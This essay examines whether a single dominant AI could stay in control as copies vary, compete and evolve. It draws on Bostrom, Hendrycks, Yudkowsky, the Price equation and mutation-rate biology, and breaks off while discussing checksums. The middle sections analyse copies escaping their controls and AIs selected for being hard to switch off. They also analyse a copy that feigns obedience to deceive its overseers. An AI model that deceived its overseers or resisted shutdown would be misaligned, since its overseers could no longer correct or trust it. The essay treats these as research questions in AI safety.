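# Whether a single dominant AI could last without diversity returning

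## What a singleton is, and what kinds of diversity could return

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Much of the recent discussion concerns one possible singleton, an artificial intelligence (AI) so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could overrule it. Some people who expect such an AI also expect it to keep its position for as long as it likes, perhaps millions or billions of years. Biology gives some reason to doubt this, because all known life descends from a common ancestor whose descendants split into millions of species that compete with, eat and depend on one another. Variants, rivals and independent agents might reappear under a dominant AI in a similar way. Several developers now have leading models of comparable ability, such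 as the GPT, Grok and Claude releases of early 2026 listed in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), so the question is whether a singleton would last if one formed.

### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the agency at the top of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition allows for different kinds of agency. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A "transcending upload", a biological mind that moves onto a computer and becomes superintelligent there, would qualify if it achieved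 world domination.

In two further examples, Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that a singleton would not need a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. A moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents followed the code and could enforce it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

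Bostrom also writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and they could decide its policy through elected representatives. A machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. It might even increase its internal diversity when that helps it reach its goals, and Bostrom mentions evolutionary algorithms as one way to do this. These programs generate many variants of a solution and keep the ones that score best. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* adds that such diversity would stay within strict limits. The entry also allows for a singleton that obliterates civilization on coming to power.

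### World governments, monopolies and identical AIs

World government is the most familiar idea close to that of a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes the usual model as a coercive, centralized authority like that of a state at home, and reports that practically nobody in the academic debate wants to establish one. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, something of an outlier, argued in 2003 that the struggle for recognition among states will inevitably produce a world state, which alone could use force legitimately anywhere on Earth. Such a state could be a singleton. A converged set of values would also be one, without being a government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations existed within reach. He allows many singletons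 in one universe, provided that they are too far apart to affect each other.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, uses "singleton" more loosely to mean a single global project that carries out all transformative AI development, either as a heavily regulated monopoly or as an international consortium. Such a project might grow into a singleton, but a regulator could still fine a regulated monopoly, break it up or license a competitor. Controlling one industry, even a decisive one, is also less than controlling territory and taxation.

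A population of identical AIs is a harder case, because it looks like a single agent. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. Identical AIs could lack that coordination. Suppose a million copies of one program each have the goal of increasing "the resources that I control". In each copy, "I" refers to that copy, so the copies are competitors. If the goal were to prove as many theorems as possible, all the copies would have the same goal in common, and the case would come close to Bostrom's example of shared values. Even then, they could disagree about how to pursue the goal and would need some way to settle the disagreement.

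### The claim that a singleton could be permanent

Bostrom suggests at the end of his note that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". He says this would require surveillance, mind control and other security technologies to develop far enough for the singleton to prevent internal challenges.

It is more useful to treat the power to prevent any threat as one that an agency has at a particular time. An AI is then a singleton today if it can defeat any challenge it faces today, and whether it keeps that ability is an empirical question. If the power had to cover every threat that will ever arise, a singleton would be permanent by definition, and an AI that fell after ten thousand years would never have been one.

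*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a country or coalition that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government. Its constitution could last for an extremely long time, because it would have no competing states and AI could help entrench it. The paper suggests, for example, that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters and let people make binding commitments of indefinite length. These tools, like the surveillance and mind control Bostrom describes, mostly address human opponents. A singleton made of software would also have to monitor its own copies and subsystems, and the monitoring systems could themselves change.

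The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether a single agent or value system could define the entire future, or even stay coherent within a limited sphere of influence. Part of this doubt concerns the AI's goals rather than its power. Under the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, which appears in *What is lock in*, values are locked in if there is an AI singleton and its values do not change over time. An AI could meet the first condition without the second. It could rule without interruption for a million years while its goals drifted until its builders would not recognize them, and possibly nothing they cared about would survive.

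### Why it matters how long a singleton lasts

Bostrom values singletons mainly for their ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples are arms races, a race to colonize space that would waste resources everyone could have used, extreme inequality, and evolution in directions nobody would want. The last problem is the most directly connected to the return of diversity.

The biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Genes are the standard example, but a computer program also fits the definition. Dawkins attributed three properties to replicators: longevity (how long a type persists in the form of copies), fecundity (how many copies it leaves) and copy-fidelity (how accurate the copies are). A mutation is a change in the information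 that passes from original to copy. The Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) defines the mutation rate as how often new mutations arise per generation. This rate is very low in genes, partly because organisms have evolved machinery that finds and repairs errors.

Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a type leaves, usually relative to the population average. It is probabilistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, so a very fit organism may have bad luck and leave no offspring. Fitness also depends on how much the number of offspring varies from year to year. A type that has two offspring every year has four grandchildren after two years, while a type that has one offspring in the first year and three in the second has only three, although both average two a year.

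Natural selection occurs when heritable differences between types cause some to leave more descendants than others. Random drift is a change in the proportions of types that is not caused by their differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates drift with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small sample may not, and for the same reason drift is stronger in small populations. If a power failure destroyed ten of an AI's twenty copies regardless of their type, any resulting change in the proportions of types would be drift.

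A niche is a way of living off some resource or situation that limits a type's competition with other types. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that the mere presence of one species creates new niches for others. A forest, for example, makes room for woodpeckers and for the fungi that live on dead wood.

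In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worries about how evolution could go in a future where minds run on computers, copy themselves easily, and compete for limited resources. In one scenario, these minds find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until the economy is productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, consciousness survives, but play, art, humour and friendship disappear because minds that only work outcompete those that spend time on them. Neither outcome requires a catastrophe, malice or a large difference in fitness. If a type that never rests leaves just 1% more copies per generation than a type that sometimes does, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations.

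An obvious objection is that people evolved too, yet they play and make art. Perhaps the evolutionary benefits of these activities outweigh the time and energy they take, for instance because they advertise the health and talent of people who have time and energy to spare. Bostrom considers this possibility but does not think it is safe to rely on. Minds that could inspect one another, or hire a trusted auditor, could prove their quality with less effort. In *What is a Singleton?* he claims only that there is no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions.

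Bostrom argues that if evolutionary pressures push in a bad direction, the remedy is to change the fitness function, which relates a type's traits to the number of descendants it leaves. A world authority could tax minds that do nothing but copy themselves, subsidize the kinds of life that people value, or ban some designs outright. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could do this, because if one region adopted such rules and its neighbours did not, the neighbours would grow faster and eventually control most of the resources.

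That conclusion makes duration important, because the protection lasts only as long as the singleton does. If the singleton lost control after ten thousand years, competition would resume from where it had left off, and the fast copiers would start gaining again. In a bad singleton, the same durability would be a disaster. Bostrom observes that when a single state stagnates, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set an example for its reformers. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it in these ways, so the return of independent agents might be the only way out.

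### Three kinds of diversity

In this debate, "diversity" can mean several things, and arguments that one kind would return are often mistaken for arguments about another. Internal variety means differences among a singleton's parts that serve its goals and that it can reverse. Heritable variation means differences among copies that later copies inherit. An independent rival is an agent that has its own goals and resources and that the singleton cannot overrule.

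Only an independent rival ends a singleton, since a world with two agencies that cannot overrule each other has no single agency at the top. Heritable variation matters because selection acts on it and might eventually produce a rival. It can also be harmless. A singleton that runs evolutionary algorithms deliberately creates heritable variation inside a process it can stop, which also makes it internal variety. Having its own goals is not enough to make an agent a rival either. The citizens of a liberal state have their own goals and property, and the state can still enforce its laws against them.

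A singleton could contain a thousand specialist subsystems under one authority. One might design chips, another run courts and a third forecast the weather, and they might differ from each other more than any two human professions do. This variety is internal, and the singleton survives it as long as the authority can retrain, replace or shut down each subsystem. Whether such specialists could do everything real rivals would do is a separate question about the singleton's performance. If the authority lost the ability to shut down one of them, the variety would no longer be purely internal, even if that subsystem kept doing its job exactly as before.

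A colony that stops obeying does not necessarily end the singleton. If the singleton can send a force and restore its rule, it has defeated an internal threat, as the definition requires. If it cannot, and the colony is close enough for the two to affect each other, the colony is an independent rival and the singleton is over. If the colony is so remote that neither side could ever affect the other, Bostrom's rule about causal contact implies that there are two singletons. Distance therefore affects both whether a colony can break away and whether its departure ends the singleton.

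A new AI built by outsiders raises the same issue of control. A small system that the singleton could find and switch off is no rival, but one with its own computers, energy and defences, which the singleton could not overrule, would end the singleton as surely as a successful colony would. A colony's government may descend from the singleton's own copies, so more accurate copying might have kept it loyal, but even perfect copying would not prevent outsiders from building an AI. To do that, the singleton would have to watch everyone able to build one, or deny them the means. Bostrom expects an agency with a decisive technological lead to do something like this, by preventing others from catching up in the areas essential to its security.

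Identical copies that have had different experiences are the least clear of the four cases. Suppose a singleton starts two copies of the same program and has one manage a mine and the other negotiate contracts. After a year they remember different things and probably handle the same problem differently. If the singleton makes every new copy from the original file, these differences are not heritable and disappear when the two copies shut down. Heritable variation begins if the mine manager makes copies of itself that include its memories and habits. The singleton still exists at that point, because it can overrule both lines of copies. It would end only if one line acquired its own goals and enough resources to resist correction.

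## Whether copying and competition are enough for evolution

One argument against a single dominant AI lasting forever is that nobody can stop evolution. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes a version of this argument from Perry Metzger in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation, and expected selection to continue wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics.

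Applied to a singleton, the argument is that the AI copies itself to do more work, and the copies differ a little because of errors or different experiences. Some of these differences are inherited and affect how many further copies each copy leaves. The types that leave more copies therefore become more common, whether or not this fits the singleton's goals. After enough generations, one of them could have goals and resources of its own.

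### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of these premises in 1970. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes his three conditions: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. Lewontin restated the conditions in 1985 as abstract principles of variation, differential fitness and heredity. These principles do not mention genes or even living things, so a population of programs can satisfy them.

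Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the three conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects variation because armies, companies and private users want AIs for different purposes, and because a varied population is less likely to share one fatal weakness. Heredity, which he calls retention, needs only some similarity between one version and the next. It occurs when developers build a model from an earlier one, and would occur if AIs designed or imitated other AIs. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse an architecture and training data.

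Hendrycks argues that AIs will differ in fitness because people will adopt some more widely than others. Accurate and cheap systems will spread, but so will systems that only appear useful or are hard to switch off. If one AI is easy to deactivate and a company's daily operations depend on another, the company will probably deactivate the first. Hendrycks also points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

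Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. But he is describing a world with many developers, and he thinks a single AI is unlikely to leap suddenly ahead of the rest. He also writes that unprecedented global coordination could "prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection", and a singleton would have the power to coordinate on that scale. His argument therefore shows what a singleton would have to prevent, but does not establish that it would fail to do so.

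### The Price equation

A population that barely meets Lewontin's conditions may hardly evolve at all. An equation George Price published in 1970 gives the size of the change. The derivation below follows Gardner (2020), *Price's equation made clear*.

Suppose that a population contains several types of copy. Type *i* makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and has a value $z_i$ of some trait, such as the probability of ignoring a shutdown order. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average, so the average of $w$ is 1. In the next generation, the descendants of type *i* make up a share $q_i w_i$. They may differ from their parents by some amount $\Delta z_i$. The change in the population's average trait is the new average minus the old one:

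$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum q_i z_i$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\Delta z_i$ gives

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \left( \sum q_i w_i z_i - \sum q_i z_i \right) + \sum q_i w_i \Delta z_i$$

Because the average of $w$ is 1, the part in brackets equals the average of $w$ times $z$ minus the product of their averages. This is the definition of a covariance, so

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w \, \Delta z)$$

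The covariance term is the effect of selection. It is positive when copies with more of the trait leave more descendants, and zero when every copy has the same trait or leaves the same number of descendants. It equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. A trait that strongly affects fitness can therefore still change slowly if nearly all copies have the same amount of it.

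The second term, the transmission term, is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted toward parents that leave more offspring. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes this term as covering everything beyond selection. In a population of AIs, it would include copying errors, lessons a copy learns and passes on, and any corrections the singleton makes to new copies.

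The equation is simpler for a trait that a copy either has or lacks. If $z$ is 1 for copies with the trait and 0 for the others, the average of $z$ is the share of copies that have it. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that the change in this share is just the covariance if no copy changes type.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 copies (1%) have a trait that lets them leave 3% more copies than the rest. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the slope is about 0.03, so the covariance is about 0.0003, and the trait's share rises by about 0.03 percentage points in one generation. Counting the copies gives the same answer. If the 9,900 ordinary copies leave one copy each and the other 100 leave 103 between them, the trait's new share is 103 out of 10,003, or about 1.03%.

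This small change compounds. If the advantage stays at 3%, half the population will have the trait after about 155 generations, and 99% will have it after about 311. But imperfect inheritance can cancel the effect. If 3% of the new copies of this type lose the trait, only about 99.9 of the 103 keep it, and its share falls slightly below 1%. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this as a common situation, in which selection improves a trait and decay in transmission degrades it until the two balance.

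Some critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, regard the Price equation as a tautology. Gardner agrees that it is true by definition and does not predict anything, but values it as a general definition of selection. Frank adds that in its abstract form it lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Hendrycks cites the equation as a formal justification for Lewontin's conditions, which is fair for a single generation. But it cannot be used to predict whether a 3% advantage will still be 3%, or still be inherited, after a thousand generations.

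### Yudkowsky's case against automatic evolution

Yudkowsky objects to Metzger that competition between replicators for limited resources does not determine how much selection there will be. His example is corporations, which compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent very closely. Much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, and a chief executive cannot be copied into the spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost.

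Stars are an even clearer case. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible at any given time, so in a sense the visible stars have been selected for longevity. But a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to new stars, so astronomers should not expect to find complicated structures inside stars that seem designed to make them burn longer.

DNA is different because it is digital, with an error rate that Yudkowsky puts at about one per hundred million bases per generation. By his figures, a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and still be there when a second gene that depends on it arises. Complex adaptations are built this way, but the process is slow and wasteful. A new beneficial mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population is about twice its advantage, so one with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance.

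I think Hendrycks and Yudkowsky are answering different questions when they seem to disagree about heredity. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between versions, while Yudkowsky requires accurate inheritance over many generations.

Selection can have some effect on the next generation even if offspring resemble their parents only slightly, and Hendrycks's condition requires no more than that. A complex adaptation needs a closer resemblance. If each generation keeps 90% of its parents' difference from the average, about 35% of the original difference is left after ten generations and about 0.5% after fifty.

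### Nanodevices with encrypted instructions

The closest case to a population of AI copies in Yudkowsky's essay is a population of artificial nanodevices, molecular machines that build more of themselves. Unlike corporations, they could copy their instructions accurately for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky argues that they still might not evolve, citing a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the instructions. With suitable encryption, changing a single bit would scramble the entire decrypted text, so a mutation would almost always produce a device that does not work instead of one that works slightly differently. Each device would also pass on a digital copy of the original instructions, so its offspring would not inherit errors made when it was built.

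Some errors could be passed on to copies despite the encryption. For example, a robot arm might fail to attach one carbon atom when it builds another arm, and the new arm, lacking that atom, might make the same mistake. Yudkowsky calls such errors "prions", after the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. He doubts that they would affect reproduction much. In his example, an ordinary device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and one with a beneficial prion does so every 999.99999 seconds. The ratio of improved devices to ordinary ones would then take about 100 million generations, or some 3,200 years, to double.

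The devices would run out of material long before then. The visible universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even devices made of a single atom could double in number only about 266 times. By then the improved type would have gained about two parts in a million on the other. The competition could continue only if a large part of the population repeatedly died and freed its material for new devices. Without such turnover, limited resources halt selection, although Metzger treats them as a cause of it. Yudkowsky imagines diamond nanodevices that eat the whole Earth and then only repair themselves after the occasional asteroid strike. In that scenario, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

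His list of conditions for complex adaptations is therefore much longer than Metzger's. The replicators must vary substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and the two must stay correlated. Inheritance must be accurate over many generations, and new individuals must frequently make up a significant part of the population. All of this must continue through many rounds.

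*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, calls replicators "units of selection", not units of evolution, if they multiply and pass on their type but never vary. Selection can change the proportions of existing types, but no new types appear. The survey also cautions that even machines with few features might undergo a kind of physical mutation, as in Yudkowsky's prion example.

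A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that anyone would keep the encryption. A device that constantly has to decrypt its own instructions is inefficient and cannot adapt to new conditions or to parasites, so devices without encryption might outcompete it. This is a serious problem in a world with many manufacturers. It is less serious for a singleton, which could encrypt all its devices and would not need to match a competitor's efficiency. The singleton would still be slow to adapt.

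Someone also asked in the comments why each device could not run a checksum, a short calculation that detects changes in a file. The answer was that a mutation might break the checksum but leave the device working. Encryption is the better safeguard here because a device with a broken decryption routine cannot read its instructions and so cannot reproduce.

### One mutation can be enough

The best reply to Yudkowsky was Nick Bostrom's comment on the essay. Bostrom accepted that the conditions on the list may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but pointed out that evolution can have important results without producing any. He imagined nanobots that keep replicating until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If a mutation leaves one nanobot's offspring without a working circuit, they can multiply exponentially. Selection needs only one step here, because the mutation only has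 to disable an existing circuit.

Suppose that a million nanobots have stopped replicating and that one mutant keeps doubling every 1,000 seconds. If it has enough material, its descendants outnumber the rest after 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. The mutant's advantage is so large that it needs far fewer than the 768 generations in the prion example, and no second mutation has to build on the first.

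Bostrom's second example is based on the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of colonizers who use up the resources of space as they race outward. These colonizers may not become more complex along the way. But if a fast-spreading type exists at the start, even a very rare one, selection could ensure that it eventually dominates the frontier, even without mutation.

This reply still requires a particular variant to arise or to exist already, so it does not establish Metzger's claim that selection pressure is inevitable. It does mean that a singleton cannot rely on evolution being slow. Yudkowsky's conditions explain why a population of accurate copies is unlikely to evolve something like an eye or a new language, but ending a singleton might take much less. A superintelligent copy already has all the abilities it needs to be dangerous, so losing one restriction could matter more than gaining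 any new ability. Encryption would help against random errors in the restriction, especially if a copy could not run at all without it, but a fault in the hardware that enforces the restriction could have the same effect as Bostrom's broken circuit.

### Domesticated and feral AIs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to another part of Hendrycks's argument. They accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions, but think the conditions are too weak to predict what kind of AI will result. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigmatic and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. In a paradigmatic case, individuals vary widely, copying is accurate but not perfect, and small changes to an individual usually have small effects on its fitness. An individual's success also depends more on its own characteristics than on luck. Empires are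 a marginal case because they grow and displace one another without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they spread at different rates but do not mutate.

AI development differs from a textbook case of natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so an AI can take its features from many sources instead of one or two parents. They also redesign whole systems at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents decide which AIs to develop and release. They compare this to the breeding of domestic animals, which also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, mainly by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

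On this view, a population is domesticated if someone else controls its reproduction. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. But the breeder's wishes determine the result. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

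Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection in an appendix. He argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little in practice, because developers who want to stay in business must select whatever is competitive. If a careful developer breeds unselfish AIs and a careless one does not, the careless developer's AIs may spread faster. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition does not always reward dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety.

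The disagreement over markets is hard to settle, but it matters less for a singleton. Hendrycks's breeder is under pressure from rival breeders, while a singleton can overrule any rival. It could choose slower or less efficient copies if they were more obedient. Bostrom's brake example also fits the comparison to domestication well. The nanobots are domesticated as long as the brake circuit works, and a mutation that breaks it makes them feral in a single generation.

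A domesticated AI that knew how its overseers were selecting among AIs could also deceive them by pretending to be obedient until selection was over. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would need to be selfish already to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the overseers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about the future of a singleton, which could lose control to a deceptive copy regardless of what had made the copy selfish.

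In a popular essay on the argument, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) admits that domestication is still imperfect after thousands of years. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle when distressed. But breeders had to start with wild animals whose instincts for self-preservation were already very old. A singleton could design its copies from the beginning, and inspect and edit them directly.

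### Would a superintelligence allow evolution?

Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent AI would submit to a "bumbling process" of blind evolution when it could design its own improvements. Some people in online debates about whether planning or selection will shape the future go further, arguing that nearly any superintelligence would want to suppress evolution among its copies, whatever its goals. A copy with different goals might use resources for something the original does not want, and preventing this should require little. If perfect copying used an extra 0.001% of the AI's resources for storage, it would be worthwhile as long as mutations would waste more than that. They add that the AI would not need mutations to improve, because it would already have optimized its hardware and could find further improvements faster by research.

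The argument has an obvious weakness, which is that accurate copying preserves an AI's goals only if the AI stays the same. If it becomes more intelligent, it may interpret its old goals differently, and error correction does not prevent that. Defenders of the argument reply that the AI would face its own version of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They expect it to make very few upgrades that could change its goals, perhaps none, and to finish upgrading itself before it spreads to other star systems. That would leave few generations for selection to act on.

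This argument is stronger on copying errors than on redesign. Error correction is an established technology with a known overhead, but the number of times a superintelligence would want to redesign itself is a guess, and a singleton that lasts for a billion years will have many occasions to reconsider. It might also try to suppress evolution and fail. People have had mixed results suppressing computer viruses and cancer, though a superintelligence that designed both the copies and the computers would start from a far better position.

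### Which premises a singleton could make false

Hendrycks writes that anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible must argue that it either will not happen or will be weak. Weak selection would mean slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. These conditions would be hard to meet in today's AI industry, but a singleton could plausibly create all of them.

A single dominant AI would probably still need copies, to work in many places and to survive accidents, but it could choose how to make them. If it made a million copies by having each one make the next, the last could inherit every error made along the way. If it made them all from one master file, each would be a single generation from the original, and neither its errors nor anything it learned would be passed on. The AI would still have to move the master file to new storage from time to time, so some copies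 would still be made from other copies.

A singleton could also decide centrally how many copies to make of each type, so that no copy could produce extra descendants on its own. This would remove competition between copies unless the allocation rule brought it back. If the singleton makes more copies of whichever type scores best on some measure of performance, types that are good at raising their scores will spread, including those that only appear useful, as Hendrycks warns. Making equal numbers of every type, or using a single type, would avoid this problem but sacrifice some performance. Longer-lasting hardware would also help, because fewer replacements mean fewer generations.

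These measures could make it very hard for selection to build up a complex adaptation over many generations. They are less effective against a single change that frees a copy from the control system, as in Bostrom's example. If a singleton made a trillion copies a year and each had a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of such a change, one would occur about every thousand years. Over a million years, the singleton would have to catch about a thousand of them before they spread.

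## How rare copying errors can be made

The one-in-10<sup>15</sup> chance that a new copy escapes its controls was only an example. If a singleton made that chance a billion times smaller, the expected number of escapes over a million years would fall from a thousand to one millionth. Living things copy their genes far less accurately than this, and whether a machine could do better depends on why their error rates are so high.

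### Mutation rates in living things

Biologists usually give the mutation rate as the probability that one base, a single letter of DNA, changes between parent and offspring. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, give a rate of 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for humans and 7.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled organism. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal*, put nearly all animals between about 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−8</sup>. A person inherits about six billion bases, so the human rate means roughly 70 new mutations in each child.

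Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and selection removes them while copying errors produce new ones. Suppose a harmful mutation arises in a share $u$ of new copies and reduces the number of offspring by a fraction $s$. If a share $x$ of the population carries it, selection removes about $sx$ per generation and mutation adds about $u$. The two cancel when

$$x = \frac{u}{s}$$

At mutation-selection balance, the share of individuals carrying a harmful mutation is about $u/s$, where $u$ is the mutation rate and $s$ is the mutation's fitness disadvantage. If $u$ is one in a million and $s$ is 1%, one individual in 10,000 carries the mutation at any time, so a population of a million has about a hundred carriers. If $u$ were 10<sup>−15</sup>, the same population would almost never have any.

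### Eigen's error threshold

If copying is too inaccurate, selection cannot preserve even the best type. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed this in 1971 with a model of self-copying molecules. Suppose that one sequence, the master, leaves $\sigma$ times as many copies as its competitors, and that each of its $L$ letters is copied correctly with probability $q$. A copy then has no errors with probability $q^L$. If we ignore the rare mutants that change back, as *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* does in its derivation, the master survives only if $\sigma q^L > 1$. Solving for the length gives

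$$L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{-\ln q} \approx \frac{\ln \sigma}{1-q}$$

With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 1% per letter, selection can maintain a sequence of up to about 230 letters. Lowering the error rate to one in a billion raises that limit to about 2.3 billion letters. The limit roughly doubles if half of mutations are harmless, according to the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*.

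Beyond the threshold, the population loses the master sequence and drifts among the possible sequences. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* calls this error catastrophe. In *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018) describe the change as a phase transition, after which mutation erases what selection had accumulated.

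Evolution can continue at error rates below the threshold. A population just below it keeps its best type but still produces many mutants, some of which may be improvements. To prevent evolution entirely, a singleton therefore needs an error rate far below the threshold. Unlike Eigen's molecules, it can also preserve information by comparing each new copy with a reference and discarding any copy that differs.

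### Why natural mutation rates are not zero

Even if most mutations that matter are harmful, selection has not eliminated them. One explanation is that proofreading and repair take energy and time, so at some point reducing errors further does an organism more harm than good. The direct evidence for this is thin. Lafond and colleagues find well-supported examples only in RNA viruses, such as a trade-off in HIV between the accuracy and speed of the enzyme that copies its genes.

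The other main explanation is the drift-barrier hypothesis of the biologist Michael Lynch. Each improvement in accuracy leaves fewer errors for the next one to prevent, so the benefits shrink. According to *The Population-genetic Environment* (Lynch, 2012), the mutation rate stops falling when the advantage of lowering it further is less than the power of random drift, $1/(2N_e)$. Here $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one.

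For example, suppose mutations reduce an organism's fitness by 1% and $N_e$ is 10,000. Selection cannot reliably favour an advantage below 0.005%. The first halving of the mutation rate raises fitness by 0.5%, the second by 0.25%, and the eighth by only about 0.004%, so the rate stops falling after seven halvings. In sexual species the rate stops falling at a higher level, because recombination soon separates a gene that causes mutations from the mutations it has caused.

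The hypothesis predicts that large populations have low mutation rates, and broadly they do. *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates* compared the genomes of parents and offspring in 68 species and found lower rates in species with larger long-term populations. But animals with large populations also tend to have short generations. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which generation time explained the pattern and population size had no independent effect.

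The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from yeast. In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) let 96 lines accumulate mutations for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly reducing each line to a single cell so that selection had little effect. If yeast already had the lowest mutation rate that selection could reach, random mutations should nearly always have raised it. Among the 44 lines in their main analysis, 19 had significantly higher rates than the original strain, but 13 had significantly lower rates, ten of them by at least half. Liu and Zhang also estimate that yeast mutates over 3,000 times as often as the drift barrier would require, and humans about 20 times as often. They conclude that selection acts against very low mutation rates as well as high ones.

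Biologists have not settled how much each explanation contributes, but neither describes a physical limit on the accuracy of copying. A singleton could devote more resources to accurate copying than any organism can. The drift barrier would not apply to it, because an engineer can make an improvement even if it would not noticeably change the number of offspring.

### Voting, checksums and codes

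The simplest way to correct digital errors is to store each bit three times and go with the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$, or if all three are, which has probability $p^3$. Together these make

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million. If $p$ is one half, voting does not help. The system therefore has to vote regularly and reset any copy that disagrees, before errors build up.

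A 2014 experiment showed that voting can make stored information outlast the parts that store it. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) describes how John Martinis's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara stored an ordinary bit in nine qubits, the very unstable memory elements of a quantum computer. The protected bit had a half-life of only about 100 microseconds, but it outlasted the individual qubits.

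Checksums detect errors but don't correct them. A computer calculates a short number, the checksum, from a file, stores it, and repeats the calculation later. If the file has changed at random, a 32-bit checksum will still match only about once in four billion cases. When the two checksums differ, the computer replaces the file with an intact copy.

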